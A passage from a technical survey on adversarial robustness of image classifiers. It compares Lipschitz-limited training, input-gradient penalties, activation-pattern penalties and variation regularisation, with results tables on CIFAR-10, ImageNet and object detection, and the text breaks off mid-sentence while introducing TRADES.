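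Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. The true robust accuracy at that radius lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

### Temperature as the control

Rescaling the logits of a finished network leaves m/L unchanged, but during training their scale matters a great deal. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) studies networks with L fixed at 1 and multiplies the logits by a temperature τ inside the loss, which is equivalent to allowing a Lipschitz constant of τ. (Some papers divide by τ instead, which reverses the direction of the dial.)

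A low τ gives larger margins for typical images but more errors on difficult ones, as a two-class example shows. Each image's influence on the weight update is proportional to one minus the probability of its correct class. If the network classifies one image correctly with a margin of 0.5 and gets another wrong by 0.1, one minus that probability is 0.38 for the first and 0.52 for the second at τ = 1, so widening the correct image's margin counts almost as much as fixing the mistake. At τ = 32 the values are about 0.0000001 and 0.96, and training concentrates on the mistake.

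Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with built-in Lipschitz limits from 1 to 128, with three runs per limit, and compared them with ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ2 radius 0.5, but certified accuracy at the much smaller radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
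|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95% | 0.28% | none |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 86.99% | 61.88% | none |
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| L = 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
| L = 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| L = 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |
| LiST | 86.59% | 43.29% | 34.52% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93% | 53.04% | 63.06% |

Tightening the limit improves robustness only up to a point. Going from L = 4 to L = 1 lowers all three figures, probably because the network can no longer produce large enough margins. These results don't settle whether a limit must reduce accuracy in principle. Adversarial training does much better against the attack it trains on, with 61.9% robust accuracy compared with 41.9% for L = 32, at nearly the same clean accuracy. Unlike adversarial training, the limited networks come with a proof of robustness, but at L = 32 it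 covers only 31% of images at radius 0.14.

The L = 128 row shows how loose a certificate can be. AutoAttack fails on a third of the images at radius 0.5, yet fewer than 1% have a certificate at radius 0.14. Such a certificate requires a margin of 25.6, and training with cross-entropy does almost nothing to produce margins that large.

LiST chooses L automatically using calibration, the match between a network's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. After each pass through the training data, it finds the number T that gives the best probabilities on held-out images when the logits are divided by it, and then divides L by T. T is above 1 when the network is overconfident, so the limit tightens, and it loosens when the network is underconfident. From starting values between 0.01 and 10, L settled near 35, within a range of 3%. Chiron and colleagues also include an option to subtract an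 offset from the correct logit during training, which forces the network to build a larger margin.

LiST removes the need to search over L, but it barely changes the achievable trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With the offset, its clean accuracy is 1.2 points lower than with the fixed limit of 4, and its robust accuracy is 1.2 points higher. The chosen L also depends on the data and the training recipe. With 1,000 training images instead of 50,000, it settled at 5.2. Calibration does not measure robustness, so an L chosen this way may not suit someone concerned mainly with attacks.

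### Penalising the gradient near each image

The global constant reflects the steepest place anywhere, including inputs that look nothing like a photograph. A gradient penalty measures steepness only at the training images. Let g be the input gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each of the 3,072 colour values. In its common form, the training objective is

loss(x) + (λ/2) × ‖g‖².

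A Taylor expansion connects this to adversarial training. For a small perturbation δ, the loss at x + δ is about loss(x) + δ·g, where δ·g multiplies each change by its derivative and adds up the results. In an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, the worst δ points along g and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. In an ℓ∞ ball, the worst δ moves every colour value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, for a total rise of ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute derivatives. So to first order

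worst loss in the ball ≈ loss(x) + ε‖g‖.

*On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* (Helland and VanHoudnos, 2021) shows that, for ℓp balls in general, training on small enough perturbations is approximately the same as adding a penalty of strength ε on the unsquared gradient norm.

The choice of norm in a gradient penalty implies a perturbation set, so the penalty favours some attacks over others. If all 3,072 derivatives have size 0.01, the predicted rise in loss is 0.28 for the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and 0.96 for the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. A penalty on ‖g‖₂ mainly prepares the network for small ℓ2 perturbations. Any benefit against warps or recolourings has to carry over from these, much as adversarial training relies on robustness carrying over to attacks it did not train on.

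Some methods instead penalise the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input. By the chain rule, the input gradient g is the transposed Jacobian multiplied by the difference between the softmax probabilities and the one-hot label. If the network gives the correct class, cat, a probability of 0.999 and dog the remaining 0.001, that difference has length 0.0014, so a Jacobian with norm 100 yields a gradient of at most 0.14. A network can therefore shrink its gradient penalty by becoming more confident without becoming smoother. A Jacobian penalty prevents this, but with ten classes it requires handling ten times as many derivatives.

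### The finite-difference shortcut

Training with a gradient penalty requires the derivative of ‖g‖ with respect to every weight. Double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun used for this in 1991, computes that derivative exactly. One backward pass computes g, and another differentiates ‖g‖ with respect to the weights, which is slow for large networks.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, replaced the exact derivative with a small step. They compute g once, rescale it to a direction d of length 1, and use

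‖g‖² ≈ [(loss(x + hd) − loss(x)) / h]²,

with h = 0.01. They then treat d as fixed and differentiate the right-hand side with respect to the weights, which takes one more ordinary backward pass. On CIFAR-10 networks this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. It also made the penalty practical on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, where training took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards against 20 for an undefended network.

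They tested 1,000 images with four attacks, one of them gradient-free, and recorded the result of the most effective one on each image. The CIFAR-10 results below are for ℓ∞ perturbations, with a penalty on the square of ‖g‖₁.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.2 |
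| Penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive with adversarial training, and it keeps 7 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training at radius 8/255. But adversarial training at 2/255 beats the stronger penalty in all three accuracy columns, and the penalty's remaining advantage is that it takes half the time. This is roughly what the Taylor expansion predicts, since the penalty approximates training on small perturbations.

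On ImageNet, an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. The penalty, here on ‖g‖₂, raised robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 from 10% to 47%, while clean accuracy fell from 93% to 90%. At radius 8/255, robust accuracy was only 4% even with the penalty.

### Where curvature breaks the approximation

The Taylor expansion drops a term that grows with the square of the perturbation and whose size depends on curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. Finlay and Oberman consider an attacker who can choose a perturbation δ of any size but has ‖δ‖²/(2r) subtracted from the resulting increase in loss, so a larger r penalises distance less. If the curvature never exceeds C, the squared gradient penalty with λ = r/(1 − rC) bounds what this attacker can gain. With C = 5, an r of 0.1 requires λ = 0.2, but an r of 0.19 requires λ = 3.8. At r = 0.2 the denominator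 reaches zero, and no penalty strength is enough for this guarantee.

ReLU networks are worse behaved than this smooth case. They consist of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, and the gradient on one piece carries no information about the next. Finlay and Oberman handle this with a quantity ω(ε), the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed the straight-line prediction within distance ε. Using the negative of the margin m as the loss, they show that an image is safe up to ε if

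(m − ω(ε)) / ‖g‖ ≥ ε.

With a margin of 1, a gradient of length 1 and ε = 0.5, the left side is 0.8 if ω is 0.2, and the image is safe. If ω is 0.6, the left side is 0.4 and the guarantee no longer holds, though the gradient at the image is the same. The finite-difference step helps a little because it also responds to curvature within a distance of h, but h is 0.01, a fiftieth of the usual ℓ2 radius. In practice, researchers can only estimate ω from samples, and the estimated guarantee failed on some of the test images.

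A small gradient, like a small L, does not help if the margin shrinks with it. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trained a network to copy another network's softened probabilities. Helland and VanHoudnos class it as a smoothness method, but it is well known to fail against adversarial examples. Finlay and Oberman attribute one version of the failure to a high softmax temperature, which reduces the gradient but also pushes all the class probabilities towards equality, so the distance to a wrong answer hardly changes.

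### Sampling instead of differentiating

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tried an even cheaper form of local control. They take a training image x, add random Gaussian noise to get y, and penalise the network φ only when it stretches the distance between them by more than a target L:

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²).

Here φ produces 16 or 64 features, and a simple classifier uses them to pick a class. One version picks the class whose stored example, or prototype, has features nearest to the input's. If the classifier tolerates a feature change of size ε and φ really has Lipschitz constant L, then φ and the classifier together tolerate an input change of size ε/L.

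With a target of 0.032, λ = 10 and a linear classifier on top, mean clean accuracy over five folds rose by 0.12 points on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 98.24% to 98.36%. It fell by 2.66 points on CIFAR-10, from 78.97% to 76.31%, and by 8.01 points on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The MNIST gain is about as large as the spread between folds, so it may be due to chance. Part of the Imagenette drop comes from slower training, since every network had 50 passes through the data. When λ rose from 1 to 100, clean accuracy dropped by 46 points on Imagenette and by 11 on CIFAR-10, but by only 0.4 on MNIST.

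On MNIST, the prototype classifier kept 53% accuracy under PGD at ℓ∞ radius 0.2, while every network without the penalty fell to nearly zero. The benefit was much less clear on CIFAR-10. The prototype classifier did better under PGD, but when an attack searched for the smallest successful ℓ2 change, the mean size of that change was 0.194 with or without the penalty.

The likely reason is that random noise rarely points in a direction the network stretches strongly. If a linear network stretches only one of 3,072 directions, it stretches random noise on average by about one fifty-fifth as much. Khan and colleagues measured an average stretch of 0.081 on CIFAR-10, which is compatible with a worst case above 4. Even the sampled pairs violated the target 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 25% on MNIST. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the robustness as empirical and claim no certificate.

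### How far ℓ2 control reaches

A perturbation, foreseen or not, cannot change the classifier's prediction if its norm is below the image's certified radius. How much this helps against unforeseen attacks depends on how many of their perturbations are that small.

Few of the interesting perturbations are small in Euclidean length. A length of 0.14, the radius used for certified accuracy in the LiST tests, allows a change of 36 steps out of 255 in one colour value, or about two-thirds of a step in all 3,072. Brightening the whole picture by one step, which no viewer would notice, is a change of length 0.22. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 10 steps, the one-pixel sideways shift mentioned earlier has a length of about 2.2, and certifying robustness to it with L = 4 would require a margin of more than 12.

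Limiting a classifier's ℓ2 sensitivity cannot always make it robust to warping, even with a better training method. A picture of a dog may be closer in ℓ2 distance to a picture of a cat than a slightly warped copy of the cat is. Any classifier that gives the same answer for every image within the warped copy's distance of the original cat must then call the dog a cat. ℓ2 control treats all directions alike, but robustness to warping requires a network's output to change very little in a few directions and be free to change in others.

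A network with a Lipschitz limit may still resist attacks beyond its certificate, and LipSSD gives some evidence on this. Lébé and colleagues started with SSD, a network that finds objects in a picture and draws boxes around them. They put Lipschitz limits on most of it but not on the part that positions the boxes, so the detector has no certificate. The table gives results for detectors trained without adversarial training, both on clean images and under a PGD attack on the box positions. The score, mAP@50, runs from 0 to 100 and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one well enough. The looser version rescales the layers, which raises the Lipschitz constant.

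| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Ordinary SSD, clean / attacked | Looser LipSSD, clean / attacked | LipSSD, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (20 kinds of object), 3 | 78.7 / 2.6 | 65.1 / 16.4 | 56.6 / 33.2 |
| KITTI (road scenes), 1 | 79.8 / 27.5 | 80.0 / 63.8 | 76.8 / 70.4 |
| LARD (runways), 1 | 95.1 / 1.6 | 95.4 / 15.4 | 94.8 / 20.3 |

The limit lowers clean accuracy by at most 3 points on road scenes and runways, but by 14 to 22 points on the more varied Pascal VOC. The radii are also small relative to the size of the images. On the 1,024 by 1,024 images of KITTI and LARD, a perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over all the colour values changes each by about a seventh of a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

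Lébé and colleagues also combined the looser version with adversarial training on Pascal VOC, using attacks on the class labels and box positions. Against those two attacks at radius 5, the combination scored 3.6 and 1.4 points below an adversarially trained SSD without the limit. It scored 1.6 to 15.3 points higher against four attacks absent from training, with the largest gain against an attack that makes the detector mislabel objects. Its clean score was 2.9 points lower.

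This is the most direct sign that a Lipschitz limit adds something to adversarial training, but the attacks are "unseen" only in a narrow sense. The four new attacks have different goals, such as making objects disappear or creating false ones, but they search the same ℓ2 ball as the other two. The main tests of LiST and the prototype classifiers are also limited to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. Robustness that transfers between attack goals is useful, but it is weak evidence of robustness to StAdv or ReColor, whose perturbations can lie far outside the ball.

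## Penalising changes in the activation pattern

A gradient penalty can fail where a ReLU network passes from one linear piece to the next. Another approach is to push the boundaries between pieces away from the training images. One of the network's ReLU units switches on or off at each boundary, so a trainer can penalise the number of units that switch between two perturbed copies of the same image. Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, combined a penalty of this kind with one on changes in the logits. Their method is fast because it runs no attack during training, but on CIFAR-10 it had lower clean accuracy and somewhat lower ℓ∞ robustness than adversarial training.

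### Counting the units that switch

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern lists the state of every unit, with 1 for on and 0 for off. While the pattern stays the same, the network computes a single linear formula. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of units whose states differ.

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and three hidden units that receive a + b − 0.5, a − b and b − 0.9. Its score is the first unit's output, plus twice the second's, minus the third's.

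| Input (a, b) | Pattern | Formula for the score near this input |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 110 | 3a − b − 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 100 | a + b − 0.5 |
| (0.05, 0.95) | 101 | a + 0.4 |

Only one unit switches between the top two inputs, so the Hamming distance is 1, and the formula changes by exactly what that unit contributed, 2(a − b). The top and bottom inputs are at distance 2. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) proves more generally that if two patterns differ in one unit, the matrices of their linear formulas differ by a rank-one matrix. Hamming distance is therefore a rough measure of how differently the network treats two inputs.

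The distance is a rough measure because it ignores how much each unit matters. If a unit's weight in the score were 0.002 instead of 2, switching that unit on or off would hardly change the formula but would still add 1 to the distance. The distance also ignores slope, since multiplying the score by 100 makes it 100 times steeper but leaves every activation pattern unchanged.

The earlier paper *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) used linear regions to guarantee robustness. At the input (0.6, 0.4), the nearest line where a unit switches, a = b, is 0.14 away in ℓ2 distance. If the network answers "cat" for positive scores, no perturbation shorter than 0.14 can change the answer, because the local formula holds within that distance and reaches zero only at 0.28. The 2018 penalty enlarges both distances around each training image. Jin and Rinard only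 sample points around the image, which takes less computation but does not by itself guarantee robustness.

### One training step

For each training image x, the method works as follows.

1. Draw a random corner p of the ℓ∞ ball, by setting each of its 3,072 entries to +ε or −ε with equal probability.
2. Run the network on x, x + p and x − p.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss on x alone.
4. Compute the squared distance between the logits for x + p and x − p.
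5. Compare the input of every ReLU unit at the same two corners, and combine the differences into a softened Hamming distance H.
6. Add the loss and the two weighted penalties, and update the network's parameters.

With f for the logits and θ for the parameters, the full objective is

average over (x, y) of [ loss(f(x), y) + γ_I × ‖f(x + p) − f(x − p)‖² + γ_H × H(x + p, x − p) ] + γ_K × ‖θ‖².

The last term is ordinary weight decay, which keeps the parameters small. Neither penalty uses the label y. Jin and Rinard reason that a classifier is robust at x exactly when it classifies x correctly and gives the same answer throughout the perturbation set, so training can use separate terms for correctness and stability.

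Gradient training needs a softened distance because the exact one is a whole number. A tiny change in the weights usually switches no unit, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Jin and Rinard replace each unit's 0 or 1 with

|tanh(αu) − tanh(αv)|,

where u and v are the unit's inputs at the two corners and α is 8. The tanh function rises from −1 to 1 and is steep only near zero. A unit whose input goes from 0.5 to −0.5 adds 2.00, the maximum, and one that goes from 1 to 0.5 adds less than 0.001. A unit that goes from 0.1 to 0.02 adds 0.51 although it never switches, so the penalty also discourages units from hovering near zero. Within each layer the method takes the ℓ2 norm of these values and divides it by twice the number of units. It then averages over the layers.

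Unlike the exact distance, the softened distance can fall without the network becoming more stable. Suppose one layer divides all its values by 100 and the next layer multiplies them by 100. The network computes the same function and every unit switches where it did before, but the unit that went from 0.5 to −0.5 now adds only 0.08 to the penalty. Normalisation layers do not rule this out, because they usually have a trainable scale.

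Jin and Rinard trained PreActResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and strengthened the penalties gradually.

| Setting | Start | End | Epochs of increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation size ε | 2/255 | 8/255 | 10 to 35 |
| Weight on the logit term, γ_I | 0.8 | 8 | 20 to 80 |
| Weight on the Hamming term, γ_H | 2,400 | 24,000 | 20 to 80 |

Weight decay γ_K stayed at 0.0005. The learning rate rose from 0 to 0.1 over the first 40 epochs, fell to 0.005 by epoch 80 and reached 0 at the end. The sizes of γ_I and γ_H are a poor guide to which term dominates, since the Hamming term divides by the size of each layer.

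Each penalty can detect changes that the other misses. If no unit switches between the corners, the network is linear there, and the difference in logits is the Jacobian times 2p. Averaged over random corners, its squared length is 4ε² times the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, or about 0.0039 times that sum at ε = 8/255. The logit term is then a Jacobian penalty that needs no extra derivatives. When units do switch, however, the logit term can be zero even though the output varies between the corners. For example, suppose a network with a single input x has two units that receive x and −x, and adds their outputs to give |x|. At x = 0, the corners ε and −ε produce the same output, so the logit term is zero. Both units switch, so the Hamming term is nonzero.

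### Manifold regularisation and the graph Laplacian

Both penalties come from manifold regularisation, which Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani introduced in 2006 for learning from partly labelled data. It assumes that natural inputs lie on a thin surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible inputs. Random colour values almost never look like a photograph, so this is plausible for images. The learned function should change slowly along the surface, above all where data are common. Since nobody knows the surface, the penalty compares pairs of samples:

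(1/N²) × sum over i and j of W_ij × ‖f(x_i) − f(x_j)‖².

The weight W_ij is large for samples close together and small for samples far apart. The graph Laplacian is the matrix L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix holding the row sums of W. For a function with one output, let f be the vector of its outputs on the samples. Then fᵀLf is the sum of W_ij(f_i − f_j)² over all pairs of samples, counting each pair once. For example, suppose three images have outputs 0, 1 and 5, with weight 1 between the first two, 0.1 between the last two and 0 otherwise. Then fᵀLf is 1 × 1² + 0.1 × 4², or 2.6.

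Photographs are usually too far apart for this to work directly. Suppose the weight is exp(−d²/12), where d is the ℓ2 distance. The two opposite corners around an image are 3.48 apart at ε = 8/255, which gives a weight of 0.36. Two photographs 15 apart get a weight of about 0.000000007. Jin and Rinard therefore replace each image with two perturbed copies and keep only the link between them, which produces the logit term. Replacing the logits with the activation pattern produces the Hamming term.

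Jin and Rinard also sketch a proof that the resampled Laplacian converges to the same limit as the original as the number of images grows. But the proof requires ε to shrink to zero, so it motivates the method but doesn't cover a ball of radius 8/255. They also acknowledge that manifold regularisation makes a function smooth on average, while robustness depends on the worst case. Random corners and the Gaussian noise that Khan and colleagues used rarely point in the direction that changes the output most.

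The later paper *An Adaptive and Stability-Promoting Layerwise Training Approach for Sparse Deep Neural Network* (Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh, 2022) keeps the penalty on outputs but drops the Hamming term. It trains a network one layer at a time and penalises differences between a layer's outputs for images of the same class, so it needs labels.

### Stable corners do not make a stable ball

Jin and Rinard justify sampling corners by arguing that if no two points in a set have activation patterns more than c apart, then no two points in the set's convex hull do either. The hull contains every weighted average of the set's points, and the hull of an ℓ∞ ball's corners is the whole ball. A bound at the corners would therefore cover every perturbation in the ball.

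The claim is true when c is zero. Each pattern corresponds to a region defined by linear inequalities, one for each unit. This region is convex, so if all the points share a pattern, their weighted averages share it too.

For larger c the claim is false, even with one hidden layer. Suppose a network has three inputs and three hidden units, each of which is on when its own input exceeds 0.25. The points (0, 0, 0), (0.9, 0, 0), (0, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0, 0.9) have patterns 000, 100, 010 and 001, and no two of these differ in more than 2 units. But the average of the last three points is (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), whose pattern, 111, differs from 000 in 3 units.

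A weaker bound holds for one hidden layer. If a unit has the same state at all the points, it has that state throughout their hull. With k points, a point in the hull can therefore differ from any one of them in at most (k − 1) × c units. An ℓ∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 corners, so the bound is useless unless c is zero.

With two hidden layers, the claim can fail for a single pair of points. Let the input be a number t, let two first-layer units receive t and −t, and let a second-layer unit receive 0.5 minus the sum of their outputs. As t goes from −1 to 1, the pattern passes through 010, 011, 101 and 100 (with 001 at t = 0). The two ends differ in 2 units, but at t = 0.4 the pattern differs from the starting one in 3. In *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how the Hamming distance from the starting pattern can rise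 and then fall along a straight line. They proved that this needs at least two hidden layers, and found it in networks trained on MNIST. *The Space Between* (2025) illustrates a related case, where two regions are closer to each other in Hamming distance than to a region between them.

This matters for the penalty because the clean image sits halfway between the two corners. In the example, the second-layer unit is on around t = 0 and off at both ends, so comparing the ends misses the change. Repeated draws don't come close to covering the ball either. In 100 epochs an image gets at most 100 pairs of corners, and the hull of those points spans at most 100 of the 3,072 dimensions, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

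### Results on CIFAR-10

In the 2020 results, the network trained with both penalties had a clean accuracy of 69.95%. At ℓ∞ radius 8/255, its robust accuracy was 40.54% against PGD with 20 steps and 10 restarts, and 36.90% against AutoAttack. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored higher, with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under PGD. An earlier version of the 2020 paper reported much higher figures, 90.91% clean and 70.08% robust under PGD, obtained with a logit term that compared different images in a batch. The revised figures above are the ones to use.

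The results on other perturbation sets look better, but the comparisons are weak. At ℓ2 radius 0.5 the network kept 57.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, which Jin and Rinard compared with under 5% for ℓ∞ adversarial training. That baseline is hard to reconcile with the results of Dai and colleagues, whose ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 had no higher loss when the attacker could also use the same ℓ2 ball. A network that Maini, Wong and Kolter trained on several ℓp attacks did better on clean images and against both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, with 81.7% clean accuracy, 66.0% at ℓ2 radius 0.5 and 49.8% at a slightly smaller ℓ∞ radius. Training it took far more computation, with 50 PGD steps per update.

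Under a Wasserstein attack of size 0.1, accuracy was 66.02%, only 3.9 points below clean accuracy. Ordinary networks lose most of their accuracy under this attack, so the method improved robustness to a perturbation absent from training. The result does not distinguish it from other defences, though, because two others lost only about 5 points. A network with certified robustness to ℓ∞ changes of just 2/255 fell from 66.33% to 61%, and one trained on Wasserstein attacks fell from 80.69% to 76%. Jin and Rinard did not report results for StAdv or ReColor. The random corners used in their training also come from an ℓ∞ ball of a chosen size, so the training had a source set of sorts.

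Training took 3 hours on one graphics card, compared with a published figure of 80 hours for PGD training. The method runs three versions of each image through the network, while adversarial training with seven PGD steps needs about eight passes, so the method itself explains less than a threefold speedup. The rest must come from other factors, such as network size, number of epochs and hardware. Finlay and Oberman needed only 12 hours for adversarial training at the same radius.

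Jin and Rinard also trained a much smaller network so that a program could check its robustness exactly. The program must check both states of every unit that might switch inside the ball, so a network with fewer switches is easier to verify. The program proved 21.04% of test images robust at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. This was slightly more than the 20.27% for an earlier method, which also trained units not to switch but used PGD to find the perturbations. Clean accuracy was only 36.66%. Methods designed for certification had already reached 32% to 35% provable accuracy with about 50% clean accuracy.

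### Which term costs accuracy

Jin and Rinard trained the larger network with each penalty alone. The last column below is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which gives the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Survivors among correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 69.95% | 40.54% | 58% |
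| Logit term only | 34.74% | 20.11% | 58% |
| Hamming term only | 90.24% | 24.87% | 28% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 52% |

At the weights used here, adding the logit term to the Hamming term lowered clean accuracy by 20 points and raised robust accuracy by 16. But adding the Hamming term to the logit term raised clean accuracy by 35 points and robust accuracy by 20, so neither term can be assigned a fixed loss of clean accuracy. The share of survivors was the same with or without the Hamming term, which suggests that in the combined network it mainly restored accuracy lost to the logit term. Perhaps a network whose units rarely switch can keep its logits steady around each image and still separate the classes, but the ablation does not test this.

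The table has no row for the same network without either penalty, so how much the Hamming term alone reduces clean accuracy is unknown. The drop is probably a few points, since ordinary ResNet-18 networks reach about 93% to 95% on CIFAR-10. Each row also gives one result at one setting. A smaller γ_I might keep much more clean accuracy, and a larger γ_H might lower it, so the table compares two particular weights as much as two kinds of penalty. The 24.87% for the Hamming term alone comes from PGD, not AutoAttack, so it is less certain than the figures for the combined network.

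### Activation patterns since 2020

Later research gives some reason to think that robust networks have fewer switching units near the data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) proves a bound relating the density of switching points near a dataset to the network's total variation, the total amount its output changes across the input space. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured a similar density during training. They placed points on opposite sides of an input along several directions and counted the units that were on at some points and off at others. In image classifiers and small language models, this count fell late in training as adversarial robustness rose.

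That is a correlation, and their test of whether it is causal is hard to interpret. They found that a few unusually large activations push a network's internal values away from the switching points. When they zeroed the four largest in a small vision transformer, the count rose from 48 to 62, and the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 40% to 22%. Zeroing four random activations changed little. However, zeroing the large ones also reduced clean accuracy from 72% to 59%, so the damage extended beyond the switching points.

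A pattern penalty must also leave the network able to tell classes apart. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Sign Code* that the pattern carries most of the information about class. When they flipped 20% of the units' signs at random, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. When they kept the signs in a ResNet-18 but replaced every magnitude with a random number, the network still classified 93% to 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They then trained networks with a penalty that pushed the patterns of same-class images apart. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, one network reached 97% accuracy on its training images but only about 40% on test images. Jin and Rinard's term compares copies of a single image, so patterns can still differ between classes. This may be why the term reduces clean accuracy so little, although Göring and colleagues did not test adversarial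 attacks.

The closest recent relative of the Hamming term did not help. Kim and Kratsios (2026), in *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum*, start from a penalty on the margin m at three equally spaced points along a random direction h:

[m(x + 2h) − 2m(x + h) + m(x)]² / ‖h‖².

This is zero wherever the margin is linear, so a switching unit counts only to the extent that it makes the margin nonlinear. *SORA* (2026) describes ELLE, a 2024 penalty that applies a similar test of linearity to the loss during adversarial training. Kim and Kratsios's penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Gaussian noise from 69.39% to 82.46%, while clean accuracy stayed at 95.3%.

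They then added a term that penalises units for switching between x and x + h. It divides each unit's inputs by the typical size in its layer, so rescaling a layer does not change the term's value. With this term, average accuracy was slightly lower on all five of their measures for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Under Gaussian noise it fell from 82.46% to 82.25% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.86% to 50.90% on CIFAR-100. These differences are small relative to the spread between the three training runs, so they show no gain and no clear harm. Kim and Kratsios point out that the term does not account for how much each switch affects the margin, which their main penalty already measures. They used a single untuned weight and trained no network with the switching term alone, and none of the five measures involves an adversarial attack. Jin and Rinard's result for the Hamming term alone therefore still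 lacks a modern test.

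## Penalising how far outputs vary within the training perturbations

Jin and Rinard's logit term compares a network's outputs at two random corners of the ℓ∞ ball. In 2022, Dai and colleagues instead searched for the two perturbed images whose logits are furthest apart and added that distance to the adversarial training loss. Their method, adversarial training with variation regularisation (AT-VR), applies their variation bound. In all their main tests, it raised union accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 13 points.

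### Searching for the furthest pair

With h again for the logits and λ for the penalty strength, AT-VR minimises

average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(h(x′), y) + λ × max over x₁ and x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ].

Setting λ to zero leaves plain adversarial training. The perturbed image with the highest loss need not belong to the pair with the most distant logits, so each maximum needs its own search. Ordinary PGD handles the loss. For the penalty, a variant of PGD moves two images at once:

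1. Draw two random points, x₁ and x₂, from the source set around the image.
2. Compute the logits for both and the distance v between them.
3. Move x₁ a short step in the direction that raises v fastest, and do the same for x₂.
4. If either point has left the source set, project it back. Repeat from step 2, ten times in all.
5. Compute v once more and add λv to the loss.

The two starting points have to differ. If both were the clean image, v would be zero and the search would have no direction to follow.

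A linear network h(x) = Wx shows why the search works. The gradient of v with respect to x₁ is WᵀW(x₁ − x₂)/v, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is its negative, so the points move apart. Multiplying by WᵀW also turns the line between them towards the direction that W stretches most, as power iteration does when it estimates a layer's spectral norm. In an ℓ2 ball the points end up close to opposite ends of the diameter in that direction, but this isn't guaranteed for a real network.

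### What the search costs

Training compute can be counted in passes, each of which runs a single image forwards and backwards through the network. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes ten passes to find the perturbed image and one to update the parameters, or 11 in total. The variation search moves two images for ten steps, which adds 20 passes, and the penalty adds two more to the update. The total of 33 is three times that of adversarial training, which agrees with Dai and colleagues' figure of up to three times the compute.

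They also tried using one step for each search, which needs about six passes, roughly half as many as ordinary adversarial training with ten steps. This kept most of the penalty's gain in union accuracy. With an ℓ2 source and λ = 1, a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had 86.88% clean accuracy and 10.09% union accuracy. Ten steps for each search gave 85.21% and 11.77%, and ten-step adversarial training without the penalty gave 88.49% and 0.33%.

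The penalty did not help with an ℓ∞ source when combined with one-step adversarial training. Dai and colleagues blame the one-step training, which performs poorly with that source. Their 2025 experiments support this explanation. They kept ten steps for the adversarial example and used a single step only for the penalty, which then helped with an ℓ∞ source too.

### TRADES, logit pairing and ALR

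Several other penalties also compare a network's outputs within the source set. The best known belongs to TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting the errors a network makes under attack into two groups. Either the network already misclassifies the clean image, or it classifies the clean image correctly but a decision boundary lies close enough for the attacker to cross. TRADES has one term for each group. For two classes, with labels y of +1 or −1 and a score f(x) whose sign gives the answer, it minimises

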